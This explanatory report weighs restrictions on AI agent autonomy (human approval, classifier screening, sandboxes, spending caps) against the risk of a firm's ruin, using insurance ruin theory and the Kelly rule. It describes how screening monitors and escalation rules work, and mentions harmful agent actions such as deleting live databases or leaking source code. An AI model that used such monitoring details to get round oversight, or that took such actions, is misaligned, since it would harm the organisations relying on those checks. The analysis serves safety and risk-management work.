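# Pricing limits on AI autonomy against the risk of ruin

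## What is traded when an AI system's autonomy is restricted?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as producing text. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and process expenses. An agent that works without interruption gets more done, but it can also do more damage before anybody notices, such as deleting a database, publishing confidential files or paying the wrong account. Most such mistakes cost little, though a few could cost more than the organisation has. An autonomy restriction is any limit on what an AI system may do without a person's approval. Organisations that impose one give up some output in return for a lower chance of a serious loss, or a smaller loss if one occurs. Insurers and investors faced similar trade-offs long before AI agents existed, and much of the theory for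 pricing them comes from their work.

Definitions of an agent vary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from the Singapore government, lists the common features as some ability to plan, decide and act independently over several steps towards a user's goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses expense claims as an example. A chatbot can read a hotel receipt, while an agent can also pick out the amount and the vendor and file the claim in the company's expense system. If the expense system flags the charge as above the nightly cap, the agent can look up the expense policy and try again, or stop and ask.

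Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of letting an agent do such things into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic weighs both against the benefits lost by not deploying the agent at all, which grow as agents take over work that once needed a person or a team. The company says better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do twelve months earlier.

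### The main restrictions

Some restrictions mainly reduce the likelihood of a failure, while others mainly limit its size. Requiring a person to approve or refuse each action an agent proposes mainly reduces the likelihood. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with this restriction. It could read files freely but needed permission to change them, run commands or use the network. Approval also suits payments, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service through which agents complete purchases with the user's approval.

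An agent can be required to get human approval more or less often. At the strictest level of IMDA's scale, a person reviews every action. At the next level, the agent needs approval at significant points, such as before it writes to a database. At a looser level, it needs approval only at critical points, such as before it deletes the database or makes a payment above a set amount. At the loosest level, people only observe and perhaps audit the record afterwards. Every approval takes somebody's time, and the agent stands idle while it waits. The protection also depends on the approver's attention, which is hard to sustain when users accept 93% of the prompts, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports.

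Automatic screening replaces the person with software. In Anthropic's version, fixed rules first let through actions that cannot do much harm, such as reading files or editing code inside the project folder, where version control records the changes. An AI model, called a classifier, then decides whether to allow or block each remaining action. It first makes a quick check that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about any action that check stopped. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings a person back in.

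Any filter of this kind lets some harmful actions through and blocks some harmless ones. Tuning it to miss fewer harmful actions generally means blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic nonetheless judged the balance good enough to replace routine approval prompts for many customers, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

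A sandbox, by contrast, is a closed environment with preset boundaries, inside which the agent doesn't need permission for each command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes limits on which files the agent can touch and which network addresses it can reach. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company combines a sandbox with approval for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox fixes where Codex can write and whether it can use the network, and a separate policy determines when it must ask to go outside those limits. Codex can reach familiar network destinations freely, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach some at all.

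Organisations must maintain sandboxes and configure them for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer may not run in one. Yet a tight sandbox can raise output, because an agent that cannot reach anything valuable can run unsupervised. Restrictions can partly substitute for one another, so adding one may let an organisation relax another.

Narrower tools limit an agent's reach more selectively. A user may let an agent read a calendar but not send invitations from it. Anthropic thinks an agent that can read a company database but not write to it can be deployed far more widely than one with write access to live systems. IMDA places agents that operate a computer and browser directly at the opposite extreme, since they can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing. Joint guidance on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website advises organisations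 never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Spending caps limit an agent's access to money, much as a sandbox limits its access to files. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the documentation for a service that issues payment cards to agents, includes a sample card with a limit of $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. The card's owner can also make it expire after one use or restrict it to certain kinds of merchant, so that an agent booking travel can pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants. The owner's software can approve or decline each charge as the agent attempts it. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports plans for similar caps, merchant limits and approval requirements on purchases by OpenAI's agents.

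With a cap, unlike with approval or screening, the organisation knows beforehand the most it can lose through the card. The sample card cannot spend more than $1,000 in a month, however badly the agent behaves, but the cap does not protect against a leaked customer file.

### The safety tax

AI safety researchers call the loss from a restriction a safety tax, or alignment tax. It is the performance, money or time given up to make an AI system safer, compared with the same system without the safety measure. "Alignment" means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by making the system safe and has no reason not to, while with the maximum tax, the safe system is useless. Real cases presumably fall in between.

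In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who was leading the safety team at OpenAI, defined the tax as "any additional cost" that arises in aligning an AI system and split it into three kinds. A performance tax is any loss of performance "caused via alignment compared to an unaligned baseline". A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to align a pretrained model (one that has learned from large amounts of data but has had no further training) well enough to release it. Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made a similar distinction in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, between competing on performance, on cost and on date.

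Leike also proposed a way to express a performance tax in money. If the safer model can match the other model's score by using T% more computing power each time it runs, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computing power, so its tax is 100%. For a model that must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, not the 40% Leike gave, as a reader's calculation quoted in *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* shows. The other nine tenths of the tasks use the same computing power as before, so the total is 4 × 10% + 90% = 130% of the original.

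These categories were made for training, but they fit permission limits reasonably well. The performance tax is the work that an agent does more slowly, or cannot do at all, because of a restriction. The development tax is the hours that engineers spend configuring sandboxes and writing rules, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay when a security review holds up a launch. Leike counted limits on use as well as changes to the model. For example, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety measures that made some legitimate uses harder, and he classed the lost usefulness as a performance tax. Rivals with fewer such measures were more widely adopted, though he noted that they differed in other ways too.

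Competition makes the size of the tax important. Customers who care about a capability can move to a supplier that has not accepted the tax, and Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where switching is easy. The tax can also be negative, when safety training makes a model more useful. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses: getting developers to accept the tax, for instance through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it. Automatic screening aims to reduce the tax by keeping much of the protection of approval with far less waiting.

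### Losses that end the organisation

The losses that a restriction prevents are harder to put into a single figure than the gains it gives up, because a firm can recover from only some of them. A firm with $10 million of capital, meaning the money it can lose before it fails, would survive an agent's mistake that cost it $3 million. With gains of $1.4 million a year, it could rebuild its capital in a little over two years. If the mistake cost $12 million, the firm would fail, losing its capital and also every gain it would have made afterwards.

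Ruin is a loss after which the organisation cannot continue, so later gains cannot make up for it. The harm therefore does not grow steadily with the amount lost. For example, a $9 million loss might badly weaken a firm that a $12 million loss would put out of business. Whether a loss is ruinous also depends on who suffers it, since a large bank could absorb $12 million as an ordinary bad quarter.

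Ruin is also a much narrower idea than irreversibility, which many safety rules use as their test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed an email to a customer as an irreversible action, though nearly all such emails are harmless. When Anthropic later graded harmful actions by coding agents, it used a scale from 0 (a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm across a whole company, such as leaking all its source code). Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. A scale like this helps sort incidents, but an organisation would still have to compare their likely cost with its own capital to know which ones it could survive.

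### One firm, three settings

In an invented example, a firm has $10 million of capital and pays out its gains each year, so its capital never grows. It can run its AI agents in one of three ways. If a person must approve every consequential action, the agents yield $1.0 million a year, with a 0.1% annual chance of a failure that costs $12 million. With automatic screening, they yield $1.4 million a year, and the chance of that failure is 0.5%. If they run unattended, they yield $1.6 million, and the chance is 2%.

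The failure would ruin the firm in all three settings, which differ only in how likely the failure is. Even if the firm still held all of its best year's gain, it would have $11.6 million to cover a $12 million loss. A spending cap or a sandbox would instead reduce the size of the loss, and one that reliably kept total losses below $10 million would keep the firm solvent.

Compared with running the agents unattended, the performance tax is 12.5% for screening and 37.5% for full approval. The usual way to weigh this tax against the risk is by expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. If the agents yield *g* a year and a failure that costs *L* has probability *p* each year, the expected annual result is *g* − *pL*.

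| Setting | Annual gain | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | $1.000 million | 0.1% | $0.012 million | $0.988 million |
| Automatic screening | $1.400 million | 0.5% | $0.060 million | $1.340 million |
| Unattended running | $1.600 million | 2% | $0.240 million | $1.360 million |

Unattended running is the best option here, but it beats screening by only $20,000 a year. If its chance of failure were 2.2% instead of 2%, screening would be better. Few organisations could know the probability of so rare an event that precisely. Full approval is much worse than either, and if anything the example understates the gap, because the 0.1% assumes that approvers read what they approve. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while automatic screening caught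 89%.

The same figures give a price for each restriction. Imagine a thousand such firms that all move from unattended running to screening. Together they give up $200 million a year, and the expected number of failures falls from 20 to 5. They pay $13.3 million for each failure avoided. If they then move from screening to full approval, they give up another $400 million and avoid four more failures, at $100 million each. In general the price is the gain given up divided by the reduction in the chance of failure:

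price per failure avoided = (*g*₁ − *g*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂),

where 1 marks the looser setting and 2 the tighter one. By expected value, a restriction is worth having when a failure costs more than this price. At $12 million a failure costs slightly less than the $13.3 million for screening and nowhere near the $100 million for full approval, so the test rejects both.

That verdict depends on counting a failure as only a $12 million loss, which leaves out the gains the failed firm would have gone on to make. An investor who owned all thousand firms might not mind much, since 20 failures a year would cost $240 million against gains of $1.6 billion. But the firm choosing a setting has one stock of capital and can't continue after a failure, so expected value may not be the right test for it.

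## When does a small risk of ruin outweigh a steady gain?

A firm that leaves its agents unattended usually does so year after year, so its cumulative chance of failure grows. In the example, the annual chance is 2%, so the firm survives one year with probability 98% and ten years with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. Its ruin probability over the decade, the chance that losses exhaust its capital within that time, is 18.3%. For an annual chance *p* and a period of *n* years, the ruin probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten years, it is 4.9% with automatic screening and 1.0% with full approval. Over fifty years, it is 64% with unattended running, 22% with screening and 5% with full approval. If the firm never changed, all three probabilities would approach 100% as the period lengthened.

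### The value of staying in business

If a failed firm loses $30 million in future business on top of the $12 million, a failure costs $42 million, and screening becomes the best setting by a wide margin.

| Setting | Ruin within ten years | Annual result, failure costs $12 million | Annual result, failure costs $42 million | Value of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 1.0% | $0.988 million | $0.958 million | $24.1 million |
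| Automatic screening | 4.9% | $1.340 million | $1.190 million | $29.8 million |
| Unattended running | 18.3% | $1.360 million | $0.760 million | $22.7 million |

Screening means giving up $13.3 million for each failure avoided, and full approval means giving up $100 million. A failure now costs more than the first amount but still far less than the second.

The $30 million is less arbitrary than it looks. Take owners who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and call the value of the continuing business *V*. They would want it to return 4% of *V* each year, after allowing for the chance of losing it:

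0.04*V* = *g* − *p*(*L* + *V*), which gives *V* = (*g* − *pL*) / (0.04 + *p*).

As the last column of the table shows, the business is worth $29.8 million with screening, close to the assumed figure. The choice of 4% hardly matters either, since screening is better than unattended running at any rate below 100% a year. Unattended running would be better only if the firm's future were worth less than about $1.3 million.

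*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models a decision-maker whose budget rises with gains and falls with losses, and who must stop when the budget reaches zero. The paper splits the value of a choice into two terms. The first is the immediate reward, where limited liability favours gambling because losses cannot exceed the remaining budget. The second is the future reward, which the decision-maker collects only by surviving, so this term favours caution.

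In one example, an AI assistant chooses between a moderate answer and a very detailed one, for a user who will leave once their accumulated satisfaction runs out. The detailed answer has a 5% chance of losing 100 points, which brings its average down to 4.5 points, compared with 7 for the moderate answer. But if the assistant has one answer left to give and only 10 points of satisfaction remaining, it cannot lose more than 10, and the detailed answer is better on average, with 9 points compared with 8. A firm that is near insolvency, or about to close anyway, has a similar reason to leave its agents unrestricted.

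All these figures assume that the firm pays out its gains. If it kept them, its capital would pass $12 million, enough to survive a single failure, in fifteen months with unattended agents, about seventeen months with screening and two years with full approval. After that, a failure would ruin the firm only if it came before the firm had rebuilt its capital from an earlier one. Under the insurance model described below, the chance of the firm ever being ruined would be 3.7% with unattended agents, 0.8% with screening and 0.2% with full approval.

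Retaining gains can therefore provide much of the protection that a restriction would. But the owners go without payouts in the meantime, and the protection holds only while the worst loss stays at $12 million. That loss may rise if the firm grows and gives its agents more to manage.

### How much safety does capital buy?

Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary, introduced the standard model of an insurer's bankruptcy in 1903, and Harald Cramér brought it to wider notice in the 1930s. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, a firm starts with capital *u* and earns income at a steady rate *c*. Losses strike at random, on average λ times a year, and their average size is μ. They are independent, so one loss tells the firm nothing about when the next will come or how large it will be. In the notation of *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015), slightly simplified,

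capital at time *t* = *u* + *ct* − (all losses up to time *t*),

and ruin is the moment when capital first falls below zero. For an insurer, *c* is premium income. For a firm that runs agents, it is what the agents earn before any failures.

Expected losses are λμ a year, and the safety loading is the fraction by which income exceeds them, so a loading of 0.2 means income is 20% higher. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* explains that the loading must be positive for the chance of ruin to stay below 1. A firm that only breaks even on average will eventually have a run of losses large enough to ruin it, however much capital it starts with.

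Given a positive loading, Lundberg's inequality puts a ceiling on the chance of ever being ruined:

ruin probability ≤ exp(−*Ru*).

*R*, called the Lundberg exponent or adjustment coefficient, is the positive solution of λ(E[exp(*RZ*)] − 1) = *cR*, where *Z* is the size of a loss and E means the average. The bound holds because, with this *R*, the average of exp(−*R* × capital) stays constant over time. The quantity starts at exp(−*Ru*) and is above 1 at the moment of ruin, when capital is negative. If ruin were more likely than exp(−*Ru*), those outcomes alone would push the average above its starting value, which is impossible.

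When loss sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which large losses quickly become very rare, there is an exact answer. *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) gives it as

ruin probability = (λμ/*c*) × exp(−(1/μ − λ/*c*)*u*).

With a loading of 0.2, λμ/*c* is 1/1.2, or 0.833, and the exponent is −*u*/(6μ). A firm whose capital equals ten average losses has a 15.7% chance of ever being ruined. At twenty average losses the chance is 3.0%, and at thirty it is 0.6%. Each extra 4.2 average losses of capital halves the risk. More income also reduces it. At ten average losses of capital, raising the loading from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of ruin from 15.7% to 4.1%.

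*Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies this exchange of capital for risk to agents. Its method prices every action that has side effects against a safe default, and allows the action only if a fixed reserve of capital can cover it. In tests across four environments, the agent had to refuse actions when the reserve was small and gained freedom as it grew. The reserve needed differed by a factor of 22 between environments, and was larger where the most serious actions were harder to reverse. In live tests on a database, with three models and two tasks, a low reserve prevented any actual loss.

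### When one loss can be enormous

Lundberg's bound fails if very large losses are too common. Finding *R* requires averaging exp(*RZ*) over every possible loss. In a heavy-tailed loss distribution, very large losses are rare but common enough to dominate the total, and this average is infinite for every positive *R*. No Lundberg exponent then exists, so there is no exponential bound.

*Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) states the formula that takes its place when capital is large:

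ruin probability ≈ λ/(*c* − λμ) × (the sum, over all sizes *z* above *u*, of the chance that a loss exceeds *z*),

where the sum is strictly an integral. For example, measure everything in average losses and let the chance that a loss exceeds *z* be 1/(1 + *z*)². A loss more than ten times the average then has a probability of 0.8%, compared with 0.005% under the exponential distribution. With the same loading of 0.2, the ruin probability is about 5/(1 + *u*) for large *u*, so doubling the capital only halves it.

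To reduce the chance of ruin to 0.5%, the firm with exponential losses needs capital of about 31 times its average loss, while the firm with heavy-tailed losses needs about 1,000 times. Halving that chance would take about four more average losses' worth of capital for the first firm and another thousand for the second. The first firm's main danger is a long run of ordinary losses, which a capital buffer absorbs well. A single loss can ruin the second firm, and however large its buffer, a larger loss is possible. Beyond some point, the second firm will do better to limit what an agent can reach than to hold more capital.

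Uncertainty about how often failures occur raises the risk further. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) gives a formula that averages the ruin probability over the possible failure rates. High rates raise this average more than low rates reduce it. If the true rate in the example is equally likely to be 10% above or 10% below the estimate, the 5 in 5/(1 + *u*) becomes the average of 11 and 3, which is 7. The chance of ruin is then 40% higher, even though the average failure rate is unchanged.

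*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, argues that single points of failure create "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". For example, a fault in one widely used model could hit every firm whose agents run on it. The argument rests on this shared dependence, and a measured loss distribution would be better evidence. But a firm that wrongly assumed thin-tailed, exponential losses would hold far too little capital, while one that wrongly assumed heavy tails would only bear the expense of holding more than it needed.

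### When failures come in clusters

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that errors are independent, but one error by an agent can lead to another. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output of that edit may then mislead it again. Many copies of one AI model can also share the same weakness.

Actuaries represent such clustering with a Hawkes process, in which every loss temporarily raises the rate of further losses. *Exact asymptotics of ruin probabilities with linear Hawkes arrivals* (2023) gives an equivalent description in which original events arrive independently and each sets off a chain of further claims, so the firm in effect faces fewer but larger losses. In the model used in *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (2025), ruin is certain if each loss directly triggers one or more others on average,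 or if income does not cover expected losses, including triggered ones. Otherwise, an exponential bound on the probability of ruin still holds.

Even mild clustering of errors can eliminate a safety loading. Suppose a firm's income is 20% above the losses it expects from original errors alone. If each error triggers 0.1 further errors on average, which trigger others in turn, total losses are 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11, times as high, and the true loading is only 8%. If each triggers 0.2, total losses are 1.25 times as high. The firm then loses money on average and will eventually be ruined, however much capital it starts with.

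There is some evidence that agents' errors cluster. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether knowing an agent's past errors helps to predict its next ones. They compared a model that includes past errors, giving recent ones more weight, with one that uses the same background information but no error history. Their first dataset, AgentLogs, records coding agents at work on GitHub. The second, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs by 12 AI models on tasks with conflicting goals and constraints.

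| Data held back for testing | What the model predicted | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs: 78 sessions, 52 incidents | When an error occurs | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs: the same sessions | When it occurs and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench: 9,017 decisions, 270 failures | Whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

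A nat is a unit of predictive score based on natural logarithms. Ten nats over 52 incidents is a modest improvement, because it means the model with memory assigned each incident a likelihood about 21% higher on average.

The AgentLogs result is also fragile. The error labels are provisional, and only 23 of the 52 incidents followed an earlier one in the same session. The researchers had explored the data before choosing this test set, and on an earlier set with 20 incidents the 95% intervals included zero. In one session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong place and three minutes later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. Nothing in the record shows that the first mistake led to the second, and a hard task can produce a run of errors even if none of them causes another. These were also ordinary coding errors, far less serious than losses that could ruin a firm. Two of the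 five authors work at Stoa, which appears to be an insurance company.

Yan and colleagues then asked how a supervisor should respond if one error does make others more likely. In their simulation, control can pass between an autonomous AI and a person who works with AI help. The person costs more but can check the work, which makes an error less likely to trigger others. Each handover carries a fee. A learning algorithm set how hard to check and how urgently to hand over, and was given a record of past incidents that fades over time. Results were scored on a combination of project quality, costs and instability, where higher is better. When the AI was in charge at the start, the algorithm scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When a person was in charge at the start, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for keeping the person there. Without the record of incidents,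 the algorithm did worse in both cases, and when a person was in charge at the start, it did worse than leaving the person in control.

How much supervision was worthwhile depended heavily on how strongly errors clustered. When errors in an AI-led project had half the baseline tendency to trigger others, the person was in control 0.9% of the time. That share rose to 46% at the baseline and 74% at one and a half times the baseline. If errors cluster, it makes sense to tighten a restriction after an incident and relax it after a quiet spell. Anthropic uses a simple version of this, a rule that brings a person back in after three blocked actions in a row.

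The researchers assumed what effect checking has and that every incident is detected promptly, so it is unknown how well the approach would work outside a simulation. Their model also penalises instability but contains no point at which the firm fails. Handovers take a variable amount of time, so the approach cannot replace an emergency stop.

### The case for refusing any risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that some risks of ruin are unacceptable whatever the gain. They reason that a one-in-ten-thousand risk looks reasonable as a one-off, but anyone who accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 exposures, the chance of ruin is 63%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

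They add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm, added up over all future time, is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite gain can balance it. A good record so far is weak evidence of safety, since the first contrary evidence would be the ruin itself. Doubt about the models is a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever proposes the risky action.

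Repeated exposure to a risk makes ruin certain only if the risk stays roughly constant. If a firm's annual chance of failure began at 2% and halved every year as its safeguards improved, its chance of ever failing would stay below 4%. A firm's ruin is also not an infinite harm, because its owners can put a finite price on its future, as they did above at about $30 million.

Taleb and colleagues would probably accept both points, since they confine the principle to harm that is both systemic and heavy-tailed. They leave local harm, even if heavy-tailed, to ordinary risk management, and they regard a person's decision to risk everything they own as mostly a matter of preference. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power but not for genetically modified crops, which can spread. By that test, a firm whose agents can ruin only the firm itself may weigh the risk against the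 gain. The principle would apply if a failure could spread without limit through systems that society depends on.

### Does every option carry some risk of ruin?

A common objection is that there may be no safe option. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle forbids both. The same problem arises in the example, where full approval still leaves a 0.1% annual chance of failure. If ruin were infinitely bad, all three settings would be infinitely bad and the firm could not choose between them.

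Taleb and colleagues call this the paralysis fallacy. They point out that people don't cross the road blindfolded, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. They also reject the claim that refusing genetically modified crops risks famine, comparing it to urging poor people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette when safer remedies exist. These answers work for everyday risks and where a safer option offers the same benefit. They are much weaker when every available option carries a systemic risk, because then someone has to compare probabilities.

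Sunstein later proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for situations where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence that it threatens human existence.

Cost-benefit analysis is also harder when there are several risks at once. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two catastrophes that would each halve a society's future consumption. Preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each project passes the usual test. Yet the society does best by preventing only one. Once it has paid for the first, a further sacrifice hurts more, and preventing the second is worth only 33% of what remains. Similarly, an organisation that approves restrictions one at a time could end up with a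 set that costs too much, even though each restriction passed its own test.

In their model, adding a second catastrophe raises the value of preventing the first from 33% of consumption to 40%, because a poorer society feels each loss more. For a firm that might fail anyway, the effect can be the opposite, because the firm has less to protect and so less reason to give up income for safety. If the firm in the example also had a 5% annual chance of failing for reasons unrelated to its agents, its value with screening would fall from $29.8 million to $14.1 million. It would be worth $12.4 million with unattended running, and full approval would come last at $10.9 million.

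### Can a restriction ruin the firm?

Restrictions reduce income, which helps a firm survive its losses. In the Cramér–Lundberg model with exponential losses, a restriction that makes losses rarer without changing their size lowers the chance of ruin only if it reduces their frequency by a larger percentage than it reduces income. The firm in the earlier example has a loading of 0.2, capital of ten average losses and a 15.7% chance of ruin. If a restriction reduces its income by 10% and prevents half its losses, the chance of ruin falls to 0.2%. If the restriction reduces income by the same amount but prevents only 5% of losses, the chance rises to 26%.

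Competition can do the same more abruptly if customers leave for a rival with faster agents. In the example, screening is worth $0.43 million a year more than unattended running when a failure costs $42 million. If losing its customers would cost the firm its $30 million of future business, adding 1.4 percentage points to the annual risk of losing them would cancel that advantage. This is almost as large as the 1.5-point reduction in risk from agents that screening provides. The objection is therefore sound in principle, but a firm that relies on it should be able to explain why a 12.5% loss of output would put it in so much danger. The objection would be easier to believe for full approval, which reduces output by 37.5%.

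Requiring approval can also make a ruinous break-in more likely, if a firm's agents must wait for it before they repair a security flaw and an intruder's agents can act immediately. This is a reason to exempt urgent repairs from approval, but it has little bearing on whether agents should make payments unsupervised.

When the ruin would be shared, competition can push firms into risks that are bad for all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The more damage a catastrophe would do, the more valuable the technology must be before deploying it is worthwhile. But the value at which competitors rush to deploy first does not depend on the damage, presumably because a catastrophe would hit the leader and the follower alike. The paper calls the range between these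 two values the suicide region. Within it, all the competitors race even though the expected result is negative, and the range widens as the potential damage grows. One firm's restraint achieves little there, so the remedy has to bind all the competitors. A firm whose agents threaten only itself can avoid the ruin by holding back.

The firm may also be able to avoid ruin without restricting its agents much. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop a shock from spreading, and changes to the available options so that none can lead to ruin. In the example, a sandbox or spending cap that reliably limited each failure to $4 million would let the firm run its agents unattended for an expected $1.52 million a year. Only three failures in quick succession would then ruin the firm. Screening yields $1.19 million a year after accounting for the future earnings that ruin would take away, so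 the firm could give up as much as $330,000 a year for such a cap before screening became the better choice.

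## How much exposure does the Kelly rule allow?

A spending cap or a sandbox limits how much of a firm's capital an agent can lose, but someone has to choose the limit. Agents with access to more capital can usually earn more, but they also lose more when they fail. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, solved a similar problem for a gambler who can repeat a favourable bet and must choose how much to stake each time. His answer, the Kelly fraction, is the share of capital that, if exposed in each round, gives the highest long-run growth rate.

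### Average wealth and a typical path

Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, describes a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. On average, each toss adds 5%. But a player who starts with $100 and gets one head and one tail ends up with $90, whichever comes first. Most players get roughly as many heads as tails, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss.

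Over 100 tosses, average wealth across a very large group of players would grow more than 130-fold, but the median player would be left with about 0.5% of the original stake. Only 14% of players would come out ahead. A few lucky players would hold nearly all the money, so only an investor who backed every player could collect the average.

The player can fix this by staking less. If they stake a quarter of their wealth, which is the Kelly fraction for this bet, heads adds 12.5% and tails takes away 10%, so one of each turns $100 into $101.25. If they stake half, twice the Kelly fraction, one of each leaves them with $100 and no growth.

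### Deriving the fraction

Suppose a firm exposes a share *f* of its capital in every period. Each exposed dollar earns *b* in a good period and loses *a* in a failure, which has probability *p*. A good period multiplies the firm's capital by 1 + *fb*, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − *fa*. After *n* periods with *k* failures, the starting capital has grown by a factor of

(1 + *fb*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (1 − *fa*)ᵏ.

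Over a long time, the share of periods with a failure, *k*/*n*, settles close to *p*. Taking the logarithm and dividing by *n* therefore gives the long-run growth rate per period:

*G* = (1 − *p*) ln(1 + *fb*) + *p* ln(1 − *fa*).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of capital. It peaks where a little more exposure adds as much growth in good periods as it costs in failures:

(1 − *p*)*b* / (1 + *fb*) = *pa* / (1 − *fa*).

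Solving for *f* gives the Kelly fraction:

*f* = ((1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*) / (*ab*).

The top of the fraction is the average gain per exposed dollar. If that is zero or negative, the firm should expose nothing.

### From a bet to an agent

For an agent, the stake is the capital its actions can reach, such as the balance of the accounts it can pay from. Suppose the agent earns 3% of the stake per period and a failure destroys all of it, so that *b* = 0.03 and *a* = 1. The Kelly fraction is 83% if the chance of failure is 0.5% per period, and 31% if the chance is 2%. At 3%, the agent loses money on average, so the fraction is zero.

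A failure can also cost far more than the amount the agent could reach. An agent with access to one cheap server might leak the customer records on it, and the firm would then face claims and lost business worth many times the server. If a failure costs five times the exposed amount, the exposure the Kelly rule allows falls from 83% to 3.2%.

| Chance of failure per period | Failure destroys the exposed amount | Twice the exposed amount | Five times the exposed amount |
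|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 47% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 83% | 33% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reason for these swings is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as

*f* = (1 − *p*)/*a* − *p*/*b*.

The first term is close to 1/*a*, the exposure at which a single failure would wipe out the firm's capital. If damage is five times the stake, that is 20% of capital, so the Kelly fraction must be below 20% however reliable the agent is. The second term is the chance of failure divided by the gain. With a gain of 3%, each additional 0.1 percentage points in the chance of failure lowers the fraction by at least 3.3 percentage points. If damage equals the stake, a firm that cannot tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk cannot tell whether to expose most of its capital or less than a third.

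### Why practitioners use half Kelly or less

Errors in the two directions have very different consequences. The table below shows a typical path's growth per period when a failure destroys exactly the exposed amount.

| Share exposed | Growth if the true chance is 0.5% | Growth if the true chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (Kelly fraction for 0.5%) | 1.57% | −1.11% |
| 41% (half of that) | 0.97% | 0.14% |
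| 31% (Kelly fraction for 2%) | 0.75% | 0.17% |

A firm that overestimates the risk grows at about half the best possible rate, while one that underestimates it shrinks, even though its agents still make money on average. Exposing only half the Kelly fraction, known as half Kelly, reduces growth by more than a third if the firm's estimate was right. If the firm underestimated the risk, half Kelly lets it grow slowly instead of shrinking, at close to the best possible rate.

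Betting less for protection sacrifices less growth when the bets are more balanced. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives figures for blackjack with a 2% advantage. Half Kelly keeps 75% of the maximum growth and raises from 67% to 89% the chance of doubling the stake before halving it. Double Kelly has no growth. Halving the exposure sacrifices more growth in the agent example because that example combines frequent small gains with a rare, very large loss.

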